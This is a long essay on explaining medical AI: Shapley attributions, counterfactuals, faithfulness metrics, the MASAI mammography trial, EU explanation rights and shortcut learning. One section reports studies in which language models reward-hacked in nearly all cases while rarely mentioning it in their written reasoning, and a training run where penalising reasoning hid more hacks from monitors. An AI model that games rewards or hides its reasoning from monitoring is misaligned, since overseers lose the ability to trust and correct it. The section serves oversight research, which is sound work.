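In *Characterising and Testing the Trustworthiness of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, a report from the UK's National Physical Laboratory, Adel, McCrory and colleagues (2025) point out that a clinician can follow some statistical reasoning that would be useless to most patients. Even two clinicians may disagree about whether an explanation is acceptable. They conclude that there are no universally agreed measures of explainability and that evaluation ultimately depends on whether the recipient is satisfied. Satisfaction is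 a reasonable test of whether an explanation is usable, but a radiologist may be satisfied with an explanation that is false.

### Models that people can read

Some models are simple enough to need no separate explanation. Suppose the hospital replaced its network with a points system that gave 3 points for a lung opacity (a pale patch on the image), 2 for low blood oxygen and 1 for age over 75, and flagged anyone with at least 4 points. A doctor could work out that a patient with only an opacity and low oxygen scores 5 and is flagged, but would score 3 and not be flagged if their oxygen were normal. The ISO/IEC draft calls this "simulatability", meaning that people can apply the criteria in their heads and get the output. Because the rule is the whole model, reading it correctly gives a correct explanation.

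This works only if the inputs are few and meaningful. A formula that gave each of a million pixels its own weight would be mathematically simple, but no doctor could interpret it. The points system also needs a person or a model to find the opacity first. If a neural network does this, the doctor can follow the scoring but not how the network found the opacity, which is the step most likely to go wrong.

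### Feature attribution and the Shapley value

A feature attribution gives each part of the input a share of the credit for the output. The best-known way of calculating the shares comes from a 1953 paper in which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley worked out how to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game among its players. In a model with d features, feature i receives

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

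The sum runs over every set S of features that does not contain i. |S| is the number of features in the set, and v(S) is the model's score when only those features are present. The second bracket is the amount that feature i adds to the score of S. The first bracket is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i if the features are added in random order. The sum is the average amount that i adds to the score over all possible orders.

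Take an X-ray with two features, a scanner mark A and a lung opacity B.

| Features present | Model's score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 |
| A only | 0.5 |
| B only | 0.2 |
| A and B | 0.9 |

If A arrives first, it raises the score from 0.1 to 0.5. If it arrives second, it raises the score from 0.2 to 0.9. The two orders are equally likely, so

φ(A) = ½ × 0.4 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.55

φ(B) = ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.25

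The shares add up to 0.8, the difference between the score with both features and the score with neither. A mark with no medical meaning receives more than twice as much credit as the opacity, which is a problem for the hospital.

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the total. Interchangeable features must receive equal shares, and a feature that never changes the score must receive nothing. If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares must be the same weighted sum of their shares.

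The proof breaks any game into simple ones, in which a particular group of features adds a fixed amount only when all of them are present. The conditions require that this amount be split equally among the group's features and that other features get nothing. In the X-ray example, A adds 0.4 alone, B adds 0.1 alone, and the two together add another 0.3. Splitting that 0.3 equally gives A 0.4 + 0.15 = 0.55 and B 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.25.

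The opacity adds 0.1 to the score of an unmarked image and 0.4 to the score of a marked one. The equal split gives it a Shapley value of 0.25, which matches neither effect and hides a difference that a radiologist might want to know about.

Exact calculation also takes much more computation as the number of features grows, because it requires a score for each of the 2ᵈ possible sets of d features. There are 4 sets for two features but more than a million for 20. Programs usually estimate the values from a sample of random orders or sets. For models made of decision trees, an algorithm called TreeSHAP can calculate them exactly and quickly. An X-ray has far too many pixels to treat each one as a separate feature, so developers can group them into regions.

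Other methods assign credit to parts of the input differently. LIME makes altered copies of the input and fits a simple weighted sum to the model's scores for them. Integrated Gradients moves in small steps from a reference image to the real one, adding up the effect of each pixel. Mamun, Soumma and Ghasemzadeh (2026), in *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health*, write that the usual methods in radiology include saliency maps, which highlight influential pixels, and Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients to produce a coarser heat map.

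### What it means for a feature to be absent

The Shapley formula requires a score for the image without the opacity, but an X-ray always has something in that place. Sarpong and Commey describe two common solutions. A program can fill the gap with values from other images, or it can average the model's output over realistic images that share the features still present. The two methods agree in general only if the features are statistically independent. Filling the gap can also produce an image unlike anything in the training data, so the score may reflect the odd-looking patch instead of the missing opacity.

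The choice of reference image can completely change the explanation. Suppose every image at the hospital carries the scanner mark, so the developers use a marked image without an opacity as their reference. The reference scores 0.5. The real image scores 0.9 and differs only in the opacity, so B now receives 0.4 and A receives 0. Both calculations are correct. The first explains why this image scored higher than an image with neither feature, and the second explains why it scored higher than the hospital's other images. However, a hospital that received only the second explanation would not learn from it that the mark affects the score.

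Sarpong and Commey give a similar example and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices alongside the results. They also warn against treating attributions as real-world causes. A large attribution to a patient's age describes the model's score for that patient but does not show whether age causes the disease.

### Counterfactual explanations

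A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input, usually the smallest one, that would have changed the result. If the X-ray model flags every image that scores at least 0.4, it will still flag the example with the opacity removed, which scores 0.5, but not with the scanner mark removed, which scores 0.2. The explanation would then be "Without the scanner mark, the model would not have flagged this image", which is short, precise and easy for a patient to understand.

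With a threshold of 0.6, removing either feature would cancel the flag. Both counterfactuals would then be correct, and a supplier who showed only the one about the opacity would give a true but misleading account. An unrestricted search for the smallest change may also find an adversarial example, a scatter of tiny pixel changes that is no use to a doctor. Developers therefore have to restrict the search to realistic changes and, if the person receiving the explanation is supposed to act on it, to changes that person can make.

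Mamun and colleagues describe a system that predicts abnormal blood glucose and could use counterfactuals to suggest how a patient might avoid it. These suggestions are more useful than a warning alone, but a counterfactual only shows that a different meal would change the model's prediction. Whether the meal would change the patient's glucose is a medical question, since the model may have learned a correlation that does not hold when people act on it.

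### Studying a network's internal workings

Attributions and counterfactuals mainly relate a model's inputs to its outputs. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the calculations in between. They record the activations (the numbers that the network's internal units produce) and look for patterns that correspond to something recognisable, such as one that is strong whenever an X-ray carries a scanner mark.

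That would show only that the network detects the mark, since a network can contain information it doesn't use. To test whether the network uses the mark, researchers suppress the pattern while the network processes a marked image, or copy it into the processing of an unmarked one. If the score falls in the first case and rises in the second, they have much better evidence that the network relies on the mark.

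In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic used such methods to study the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When the model added 36 and 59, one part of the network estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model instead described the school method of carrying the one. The researchers also reported that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Such work can expose a false explanation, but it takes expertise and often leaves much of the calculation unexplained.

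### Measuring faithfulness

Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what produced the output. Evaluators have no list of the true reasons to compare an explanation with, so most tests change the input and check whether the effect on the output matches what the explanation implies.

One widely used measure, infidelity, compares predicted and actual changes in the score:

INFD = E[(φᵀI − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²]

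Here x is the input, s is the model's score, I is the part of the input that the tester removes, and φᵀI is the fall in the score that the attribution predicts. E is the average over all removals in the test. A lower result is better.

In the X-ray example, removing A lowers the score by 0.7, removing B lowers it by 0.4 and removing both lowers it by 0.8. The Shapley values predict 0.55, 0.25 and 0.8, so their average squared error is (0.0225 + 0.0225 + 0)/3 = 0.015. An attribution of 0.7 to A and 0.4 to B predicts the single removals exactly but predicts a fall of 1.1 when both are removed. Its average squared error is 0.09/3 = 0.03, which is higher than that of the Shapley values. If the tester removes only one feature at a time, however, this second attribution has the lower error, at 0 compared with 0.0225.

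Testers often use sufficiency and comprehensiveness to check explanations that pick out a few important features. Sufficiency is the fall in the model's score when it sees only the chosen features, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the fall when the tester removes only the chosen features, so higher is better. The two measures can disagree. For example, a model might score 0.9 on an X-ray that shows a scanner mark (A), an opacity (B) and an enlarged heart (C), but 0.5 with A alone, 0.2 with B alone, 0.5 with A and C, and 0.8 with B and C. An explanation that chooses A then has better sufficiency than one that chooses B (0.4 against 0.7) but worse comprehensiveness (0.1 against 0.4).

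| Explanation | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| "The mark" (A) | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 |
| "The opacity" (B) | 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |

The mark is the better explanation by the first measure, and the opacity is better by the second. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, proved that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

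*CID* (2025) uses versions of sufficiency and comprehensiveness that add or remove features one after another. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) uses a score from −1 to 1 that measures how well the attributions match the changes in the prediction.

Some researchers have concluded from such conflicts that certain measures are too unreliable for real use. Shanklin and colleagues disagree, arguing that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement and that each measure completes it by specifying which comparisons to make, what counts as a good result for each, and how to combine them. The right choices then depend on the purpose. For instance, if a hospital wants to know whether masking the scanner marks would change the flags, comprehensiveness is more relevant than sufficiency. The argument is persuasive, but this flexibility also lets a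 supplier try several measures and report the most flattering one. An auditor would do well to have the measure chosen and justified before anyone sees the results.

### Randomisation checks and disagreement between methods

In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues proposed a more basic test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, and checked whether the saliency maps changed. A map that shows what the network has learned should look very different after this. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation, which produced sharp pictures, gave nearly the same map through much of the process because it was mostly tracing edges in the image. They also trained networks on shuffled labels and got similar results.

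Later work questioned the test's reliability. In 2021, Yona and Greenfeld argued that some of these results came from the choice of images and tasks rather than the methods themselves. Binder and colleagues showed in 2023 that uninformative, noise-like maps can easily pass. They also found that randomising a network from the output end leaves much of the earlier processing intact, so even a good map should change only partly. Failing the test is still a reason to investigate a method, but passing it is only weak evidence of faithfulness.

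Another check is to compare several methods on the same output. Sarpong and Commey report that Krishna and colleagues did this with six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, on a scale where 1 means that both rank the features in the same order and 0 means that the orders are unrelated. A radiologist could therefore see a different region marked as most important after changing a software setting. Disagreement does not prove that any of the methods is wrong, as the two reference images showed, and methods that agree may all be misleading in the same way because they share an assumption.

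Developers can avoid part of this difficulty by testing explanation methods on models whose correct explanation they already know. *XAI-Units* (2025) borrows unit tests from software engineering, which use small, controlled cases to check one kind of behaviour at a time. If a developer builds a model that ignores feature C, any method that gives C a large share of the credit has failed. Passing such a test doesn't guarantee that a method will work on a large network, but failing is a good reason not to use it there.

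### A language model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which provides an explanation anyone can read. But this explanation is itself an output of the network, and it may leave out whatever determined the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one option. When the hint led a model to switch to the suggested answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it.

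In one experiment, researchers trained models in six artificial settings that allowed reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task as intended. The models used the hack in more than 99% of cases, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

Both named models are now old, so the exact percentages may not apply to their successors. Written reasoning may also be more informative on hard problems, because a model can follow a hint without writing anything down but may be unable to finish a long calculation without recording the steps. The hint experiment offers little support for this, because both models mentioned the hints less often on the harder of its two sets of questions.

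Training can also make written reasoning less informative. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for reward hacking was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so anyone who monitored the run by counting them would have concluded that hacking had fallen by more than half. But features of the solutions that are typical of hacking increased by 26%, and the share of hacks that the model used without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

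This was a small run, not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to other models. Google also examined a comparable run in which the penalty no longer applied to the reasoning, and mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, which makes it more likely that the penalty caused the change. Google cites the episode as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Even at the end of the affected run, the model mentioned almost two-thirds of its hacks. Written reasoning is therefore a good place to look for faults, but finding none there is only weak evidence that the model has none.

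### Whether people decide better with explanations

A faithful explanation may still not help anyone. To measure how much it helps, experimenters show some people only the AI's output and others the output with an explanation, then compare how often each group is right.

Whether explanations improve people's decisions depends on the task. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments. In one, people tried to detect deceptive texts, and all three kinds of explanation reliably improved their decisions. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations did little. The paper argues that this was predictable, because those explanations contained hardly any useful information that people lacked. By the same reasoning, a heat map over an obvious opacity will probably not help a radiologist much. Learning that the model's score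 depends on a scanner mark might help, since the radiologist could not have worked that out from the image.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained AI advice with a procedure in which a person and the AI judge each case independently and, if they disagree, a second person decides. It used data from 1,423 people who had made 50,390 decisions with explained AI advice under 16 conditions. The independent procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. Among expert dermatologists, advice with explanations was no better than advice alone, while the independent procedure raised accuracy by 3 percentage points. A hospital with a limited budget may therefore do better to pay for a second reader than for explanations such as heat maps.

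Better explanations are possible, at least for some tasks. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a human or an AI had written a text. Without help, they were right 50.2% of the time, about the same as guessing. Five ordinary kinds of explanation raised their accuracy to between 51.2% and 55.2%, but none raised accuracy on AI-written texts above 50%. Explanations from a model trained on records of people's decisions raised overall accuracy to 63.8%.

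The same training reached only 55.2% when it used decisions simulated by a language model. The model imitated people poorly. With the untrained explanations, it judged 76.4% of the texts correctly, while people were close to guessing. A supplier who tests explanations on another AI could easily overestimate how much they will help a doctor.

Making explanations more convincing does not seem to help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's prediction were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar among people who saw neutral explanations, but lower with the two kinds of explanation designed to vary in persuasiveness. This analysis was exploratory, so it is weak evidence on its own. Still, it is consistent with the ISO/IEC draft, which lists excessive persuasion and confirmation bias as concerns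 about explanations, and it is another reason not to rely on user satisfaction as a measure of quality.

### What explanations can and cannot answer

The radiologist can use a faithful explanation to learn which factors mattered for a particular flag. A patient can use it to contest the result, perhaps by pointing out that the opacity is an old scar. A developer can use it to decide where to look for a fault. If the scanner mark is given most of the weight in the explanation for one image, the developer can cover the mark on a thousand images and count how many flags disappear.

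That count is a test result. Explanations do not reveal how often the system fails, because they describe how the model reached an output, not whether the output was right. Every one of the X-ray model's false alarms could have a faithful explanation that points to a real opacity in a patient who could safely have waited. Missed cases are even harder to find through explanations. The model did not flag the 100 urgent patients it missed, so nobody is likely to ask for an explanation. ISO/IEC includes error analysis among its approaches to explainability, which would help, but like any other test, error analysis needs the correct answers.

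An explanation also cannot settle whether the system's use is acceptable. Anyone can read the whole points system above and see that it gives an extra point to patients over 75. Doctors and patients could agree on exactly how that rule works and still disagree about whether older people should go first.

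## Whether a reliable system also needs to be explainable

Suppose the X-ray model passes every test at the second hospital, but nobody can say why it flags one patient and not another. Several philosophers and medical researchers think it is acceptable for the hospital to use it anyway, and they usually base their argument on how doctors already choose treatments.

### The comparison with medicine

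The argument runs as follows:

1. Doctors may use a treatment that nobody can explain if good trials show that it works.
2. The trial results are what justify using it, so an explanation is welcome but unnecessary.
3. An AI system can have equally good test results.
4. Therefore doctors may use an AI system that nobody can explain, for the tasks on which it has done well.

It is hard to dispute that a treatment can be reliable without an explanation of how it works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and they are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. They have also harmed patients by relying on plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, and it took a series of trials to show that they were wrong.

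In 2019, the philosopher Alex John London made the best-known case for putting accuracy before explainability. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need!*, summarises it as an argument from harm: less accurate systems miss diseases and send healthy people for needless tests, so doctors should put accuracy first. London called the advice to prioritise explainability "unwarranted in domains where our knowledge of underlying causal systems is lacking". The argument therefore gives engineers no excuse for failing to explain a bridge, because they know why it stands up.

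In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) defend a more general theory called computational reliabilism. According to this theory, people are justified in believing a system's outputs if a reliable process produced them, whether or not anyone can follow the process. Durán and Jongsma adopt four signs of reliability from earlier work on computer simulations: checks against known solutions and experimental data, robustness analysis, a record of past successes and failures, and the judgement of experts. A doctor could then justifiably believe that a chemotherapy dose calculated by an opaque system is correct.

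They also doubt that explanation software can do better. Its users need a reason to believe that it describes the model correctly, and the software may be as opaque as the model. This is a good argument against accepting a heat map at face value. The argument is weaker where developers have tested the explanation's faithfulness, and it does not apply to a points system that doctors can read for themselves.

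Krishnan (2020), another philosopher, considers three purposes that explanations are supposed to serve. According to Buijsman, she argues that reliability is enough to justify believing an output, that comparing outcomes across groups can reveal discrimination without examining the model's inner workings, and that people who disagree with a model need only know which features it considered. The last claim looks weak, because experiments that showed people the importance of each feature found little or no improvement in their decisions. Grote, Genin and Sullivan note in *Reliability in Machine Learning* that Krishnan still considers transparency important for scientific discovery and public trust.

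Medical researchers base the argument more on their disappointment with the available explanations. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence* that current methods can mislead doctors about individual patients. They recommend thorough validation instead and warn against requiring explainability for clinical use. Ghassemi does see a use for explanations in auditing and monitoring systems, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* gives a similar warning and notes that many of the AI devices cleared by the US Food and Drug Administration already use models that nobody can interpret.

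### The Swedish mammography trial

The third premise needs an AI system backed by the kind of evidence that doctors expect for a drug. One of the best examples comes from MASAI, a randomised trial in Sweden's breast-screening programme. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results for about 106,000 women who joined in 2021 and 2022. Half had standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. For the other half, software sorted the mammograms by risk and helped radiologists detect cancers. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. The software was Transpara, a commercial product based on a convolutional neural network, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*.

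The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. The meta-analysis *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* gives the trial's detection rates, shown in the first row below.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
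| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found more cancers without raising more false alarms and cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%. Sensitivity was higher across age groups and breast densities, and for invasive cancers, but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue.

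The evidence on interval cancers is less clear. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no more than 20% worse, and it only just did so, with an upper limit of 1.18.

Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, this is 6.4/(6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Per 1,000 women, the AI group had 1.4 more cancers found at screening but only 0.21 fewer interval cancers, so most of the rise in sensitivity came from finding more cancers. Some of these additional cancers might otherwise have surfaced after the two years, and others might never have caused harm. The results do not show whether fewer women will die.

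Even so, the trial strongly supports the third premise. It showed that this software, used in this way in the Swedish programme, improved detection, and nobody had to explain the network's scores to establish that. But the trial did not compare the software with a more explainable version, so it does not rule out a benefit from explanations. A radiologist also read every mammogram, so the trial is not evidence for using the software without a radiologist.

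Other ways of using AI have produced different results. In ScreenTrustCAD, another prospective trial, replacing one of two radiologists with AI left the detection rate about the same, at 1.04 times the standard rate. In a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each mammogram, AI support raised detection by 13.8%. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools these two studies with the Swedish trial, but advises against using the pooled figure because the studies were designed to answer different questions. The claim that AI works in breast screening is therefore vague without a description of how the AI is used.

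### Conditions that nobody tested

Good test results do come with a mathematical guarantee, as Grote and colleagues explain, but it has strict conditions. Suppose the N test images are a random sample of those the model will meet, and the developers did not use them to choose the model. One standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, then gives

P(|measured accuracy − true accuracy| ≥ t) ≤ 2e^(−2Nt²)

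For the X-ray model's 10,000 images and a difference of 2 percentage points, the right-hand side is 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.07%. So before the test, there was less than one chance in a thousand that the result would be wrong by 2 points or more. The formula gives no such guarantee for images from a different source. Freiesleben and Grote mention a model that detected diabetic eye disease as well as certified specialists during development. In a field study in Thailand, it could not grade many of the images because the lighting was not ideal.

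Defenders of testing can reply that doctors should use a system only where it has been tested, just as regulators approve a drug for particular conditions. Durán and Jongsma accept that reliability varies between institutions. Their example is Watson for Oncology, IBM's system for recommending cancer treatments, whose reliability differed between a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen.

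But somebody still has to decide what counts as the same conditions, because every new patient and machine differs from the tested ones in some way. The comparison with medicine is weakest here, since doctors who cannot explain a drug usually still know enough physiology to worry about a patient's kidneys and ignore their hair colour. For the X-ray model, a new label printer might matter more than a new scanner if the model relies on the labels. A hospital that doesn't know whether it does can't tell which changes call for a new test.

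In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and found that patients with asthma appeared to be at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals tended to send these patients straight to intensive care, which saved many of them. But a hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to send home would have put asthma patients in danger. Testing on more patients from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem, because the pattern held for them too. The researchers noticed it because one of the models was a set of readable rules.

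London replies that the prediction was correct for patients who received the usual care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a decision nobody had tested. That is right, but someone has to notice the difference, and in this case a readable rule made it obvious.

Hospitals can also monitor a system's results after they start using it. This works well when they can discover mistakes quickly. But in breast screening, a missed cancer may take two years to appear, and by then hospitals may have used the software to screen many thousands more women.

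The people who plan the tests need to know roughly what the model relies on. It doesn't follow that every radiologist needs an explanation for every image, which would be a much larger demand.

Grote and colleagues raise a related problem for computational reliabilism. A record of success and the judgement of experts are good evidence in a settled field, but a new AI system has little record, and experts may still disagree about how to use it. Two of the four signs of reliability are therefore weakest when the hospital most needs them.

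### Accurate systems and poor decisions

A system's accuracy is also a poor guide to the decisions that people make with it. Buijsman describes an experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time without help and 53.9% with an AI that was 86% accurate, because they usually kept their own answer when the AI disagreed. In another study, 181 recruiters assessed job candidates. Those with an 85% accurate AI did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because the better AI made them less careful.

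These results are evidence against the view that accuracy is all that matters, but not against testing, because a trial can measure the decisions of people and software together, as the Swedish trial did. Buijsman concedes that if an opaque system still leads to better results in practice, there is no argument against it based on outcomes. Ordinary explanations may not solve the problem, although Buijsman cites a few studies in which explanations designed for the task reduced overreliance. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) defends explainable AI while accepting that some of its critics' concerns are valid.

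### Readable models that perform as well

London's argument relies on the assumption that explainability reduces accuracy. Rudin (2019), in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*, calls it a myth that this trade-off is necessary. She objects to explaining opaque models after the fact and wants developers to build readable ones instead. One of her examples is a short list of rules that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, using little more than age and criminal record. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary system that US courts have used. If a readable model performs as well as an opaque one, London's argument provides no reason to choose the opaque one.

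Buijsman cites several empirical studies that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. However, much of the evidence for interpretable models comes from tables, where each column already means something, such as a person's age. Images are a harder case, and the software in the Swedish trial was a neural network. Durán and Jongsma ask whether insisting on interpretable models would defeat the purpose of using AI. It might for some tasks, but developers can find out by training both kinds of model and comparing them on the same patients.

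Grote suggests in *The Allure of Simplicity* that opacity is a problem to the extent that it stops a model from working in new places or makes it harder for doctors to make good decisions with the model's help. On this view, readability has no value of its own in medicine. Philosophers who believe in a right to explanation would disagree.

### Whether people are owed reasons

Suppose a lender's model is almost always right, but it turns down an applicant who would have repaid the loan. The model's low error rate doesn't help the applicant, who needs to know what counted against them to contest the decision or do better next time. Vredenburgh (2022) bases a right to explanation on this need, which she calls informed self-advocacy. It includes being able to plan within a system of rules and to hold someone to account when the system goes wrong. Buijsman groups her with Vaassen, who argues that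 people need explanations to shape their own lives, and Lazar, who argues that power over people is legitimate only if those who hold it can explain how they use it. All three hold that better outcomes would not be enough without explanations.

Durán and Jongsma reply that doctors are responsible for using MRI scanners they could not fully explain, so they can be responsible for using opaque AI as well. They also argue that if a system offers a patient only one treatment, the lack of choice threatens the patient's autonomy, and a transparent system could impose that just as easily. This second reply is convincing for treatment, where a doctor can discuss the options whatever software suggested them. It does not help the loan applicant, because nobody offers them any options.

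They also accept that reliability is not enough to justify acting on a result. If a system correctly predicts that a premature baby is at high risk of infection, one doctor may give antibiotics at once, and another may wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both are trying to be safe, and the prediction doesn't show which of them is right. In *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) discuss this gap between being justified in believing a result and being justified in acting on it, and still see reasons for fear.

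As a compromise, Buijsman proposes using opaque AI only where people can still explain the final decision without it. One health insurer's software approves straightforward claims automatically and sends the rest to employees, who assess them without AI and can therefore explain any refusal. This works because an automatic approval harms no claimant. In the X-ray queue, however, the patients the model doesn't flag wait longer, and no radiologist has decided that they should.

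### The right to an explanation in EU law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a fully automated decision significantly affects them. The EU Court of Justice interpreted this phrase on 27 February 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). The case arose after a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month, following an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet.

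The court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A counterfactual explanation, which tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result, might be enough, but a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

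Under the ruling, the right to an explanation does not depend on whether the credit score was accurate, so a company cannot refuse a request for reasons by citing good test results. The explanation must also cover the principles "actually applied", so a plausible account constructed afterwards is not enough. A company that uses an opaque model therefore has a legal reason to care whether its explanations are faithful to what the model did.

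Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" from organisations that use certain high-risk systems, including many of those for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The right applies when a decision based on the system's output has legal or similarly significant effects on a person who believes it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person can ask the organisation to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This is close to Buijsman's position, since the organisation must explain the decision, not how the model works internally.

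Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems, which are in a different chapter. They include the rule that determines which systems are high-risk, so postponing them could leave Article 86 with little to apply to until they take effect.

Patients in the X-ray queue might not benefit from either right. Under the GDPR, they would have to show that software alone set the order and that waiting affected them significantly. Article 86 of the EU AI Act applies to listed uses, which include emergency triage but not medical imaging in general.

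### What more evidence could settle

Much of this dispute is empirical. The second hospital can measure whether the X-ray model works on a fourth scanner, whether a readable model misses more patients, and whether radiologists make better decisions when they see explanations. London and Rudin could disagree about these questions even if they agreed on every moral one, and the results for the X-ray model might support either of them.

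Even if every hospital ran a trial as large as the Swedish one and got excellent results, Vredenburgh could still say that the people affected are owed reasons. Someone who thinks patients are owed only the best available care would disagree, and no trial could show who was right.

Evidence can at least show how much is at stake in the disagreement. If a readable model found 880 of the 1,000 urgent cases and the opaque one found 900, choosing the readable model would give everyone reasons they could check, but it would mean missing 20 more patients, to whom the hospital also has obligations.

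## How explanations and robustness tests check each other

An explanation can suggest that a model relies on the wrong part of its input, and a robustness test can then show whether it does and how much that matters. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it predicts the right answer in the training data but doesn't do so reliably elsewhere. The mark that some scanners leave on X-rays could be one.

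### Testing the scanner mark

On one X-ray, the scanner mark's Shapley value was more than twice that of the lung opacity. Suppose the developers find the same pattern on many other images and learn that the mark comes from a portable scanner that staff use for patients too ill to move. The mark would then predict urgency at the first hospital, even though it has nothing to do with the patients' lungs.

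To find out whether the model depends on it, the developers cover the mark and measure sensitivity again, with a tolerance of 5 percentage points. To separate the loss of the mark from the effect of an odd-looking patch, they also try covering an equally large area of empty background. Finally, they add the mark to images from scanner C at the second hospital, which doesn't leave one. These results are invented:

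| Images | Sensitivity | False alarms among non-urgent cases |
|---|---|---|
| First hospital, unaltered | 90% | 10% |
| First hospital, background patch covered | 89% | 10% |
| First hospital, mark covered | 79% | 7% |
| Scanner C, unaltered | 79% | 7% |
| Scanner C, mark added | 89% | 16% |

Covering the mark lowers performance by 11 points and covering the background lowers it by 1, so the mark accounts for about 10 points and the model fails the test. Adding the mark to scanner C's images restores almost all the missing sensitivity, which is good evidence that its absence caused the fall there. Adding the mark also more than doubles the false alarms, because the model now flags healthy patients whose images have it.

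The developers knew from the explanation that the mark affected some scores, so they did not have to guess which of the many differences between the scanners to test. They learned only from the test that the mark decided the result for about one urgent patient in ten.

### Three studies of shortcuts

Shortcuts are also known as "Clever Hans" behaviour, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. As *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts, Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. Hiding the questioner's face tested robustness in the same way as covering the scanner mark.

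Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Confounding variables can degrade generalization performance of radiological deep learning models*, studied pneumonia detection with 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. A neural network trained on the NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUROC of 0.931 on new images from those sources, but only 0.815 on images from Indiana.

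The high first figure owed a lot to the difference between the two hospitals. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH ones, so about 91.5% of all the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, compared with 20.1% of the others. Consider a rule that ignores the lungs and simply ranks every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image. If ties count as half, its AUROC is

(1 + 0.915 − 0.201) / 2 ≈ 0.86

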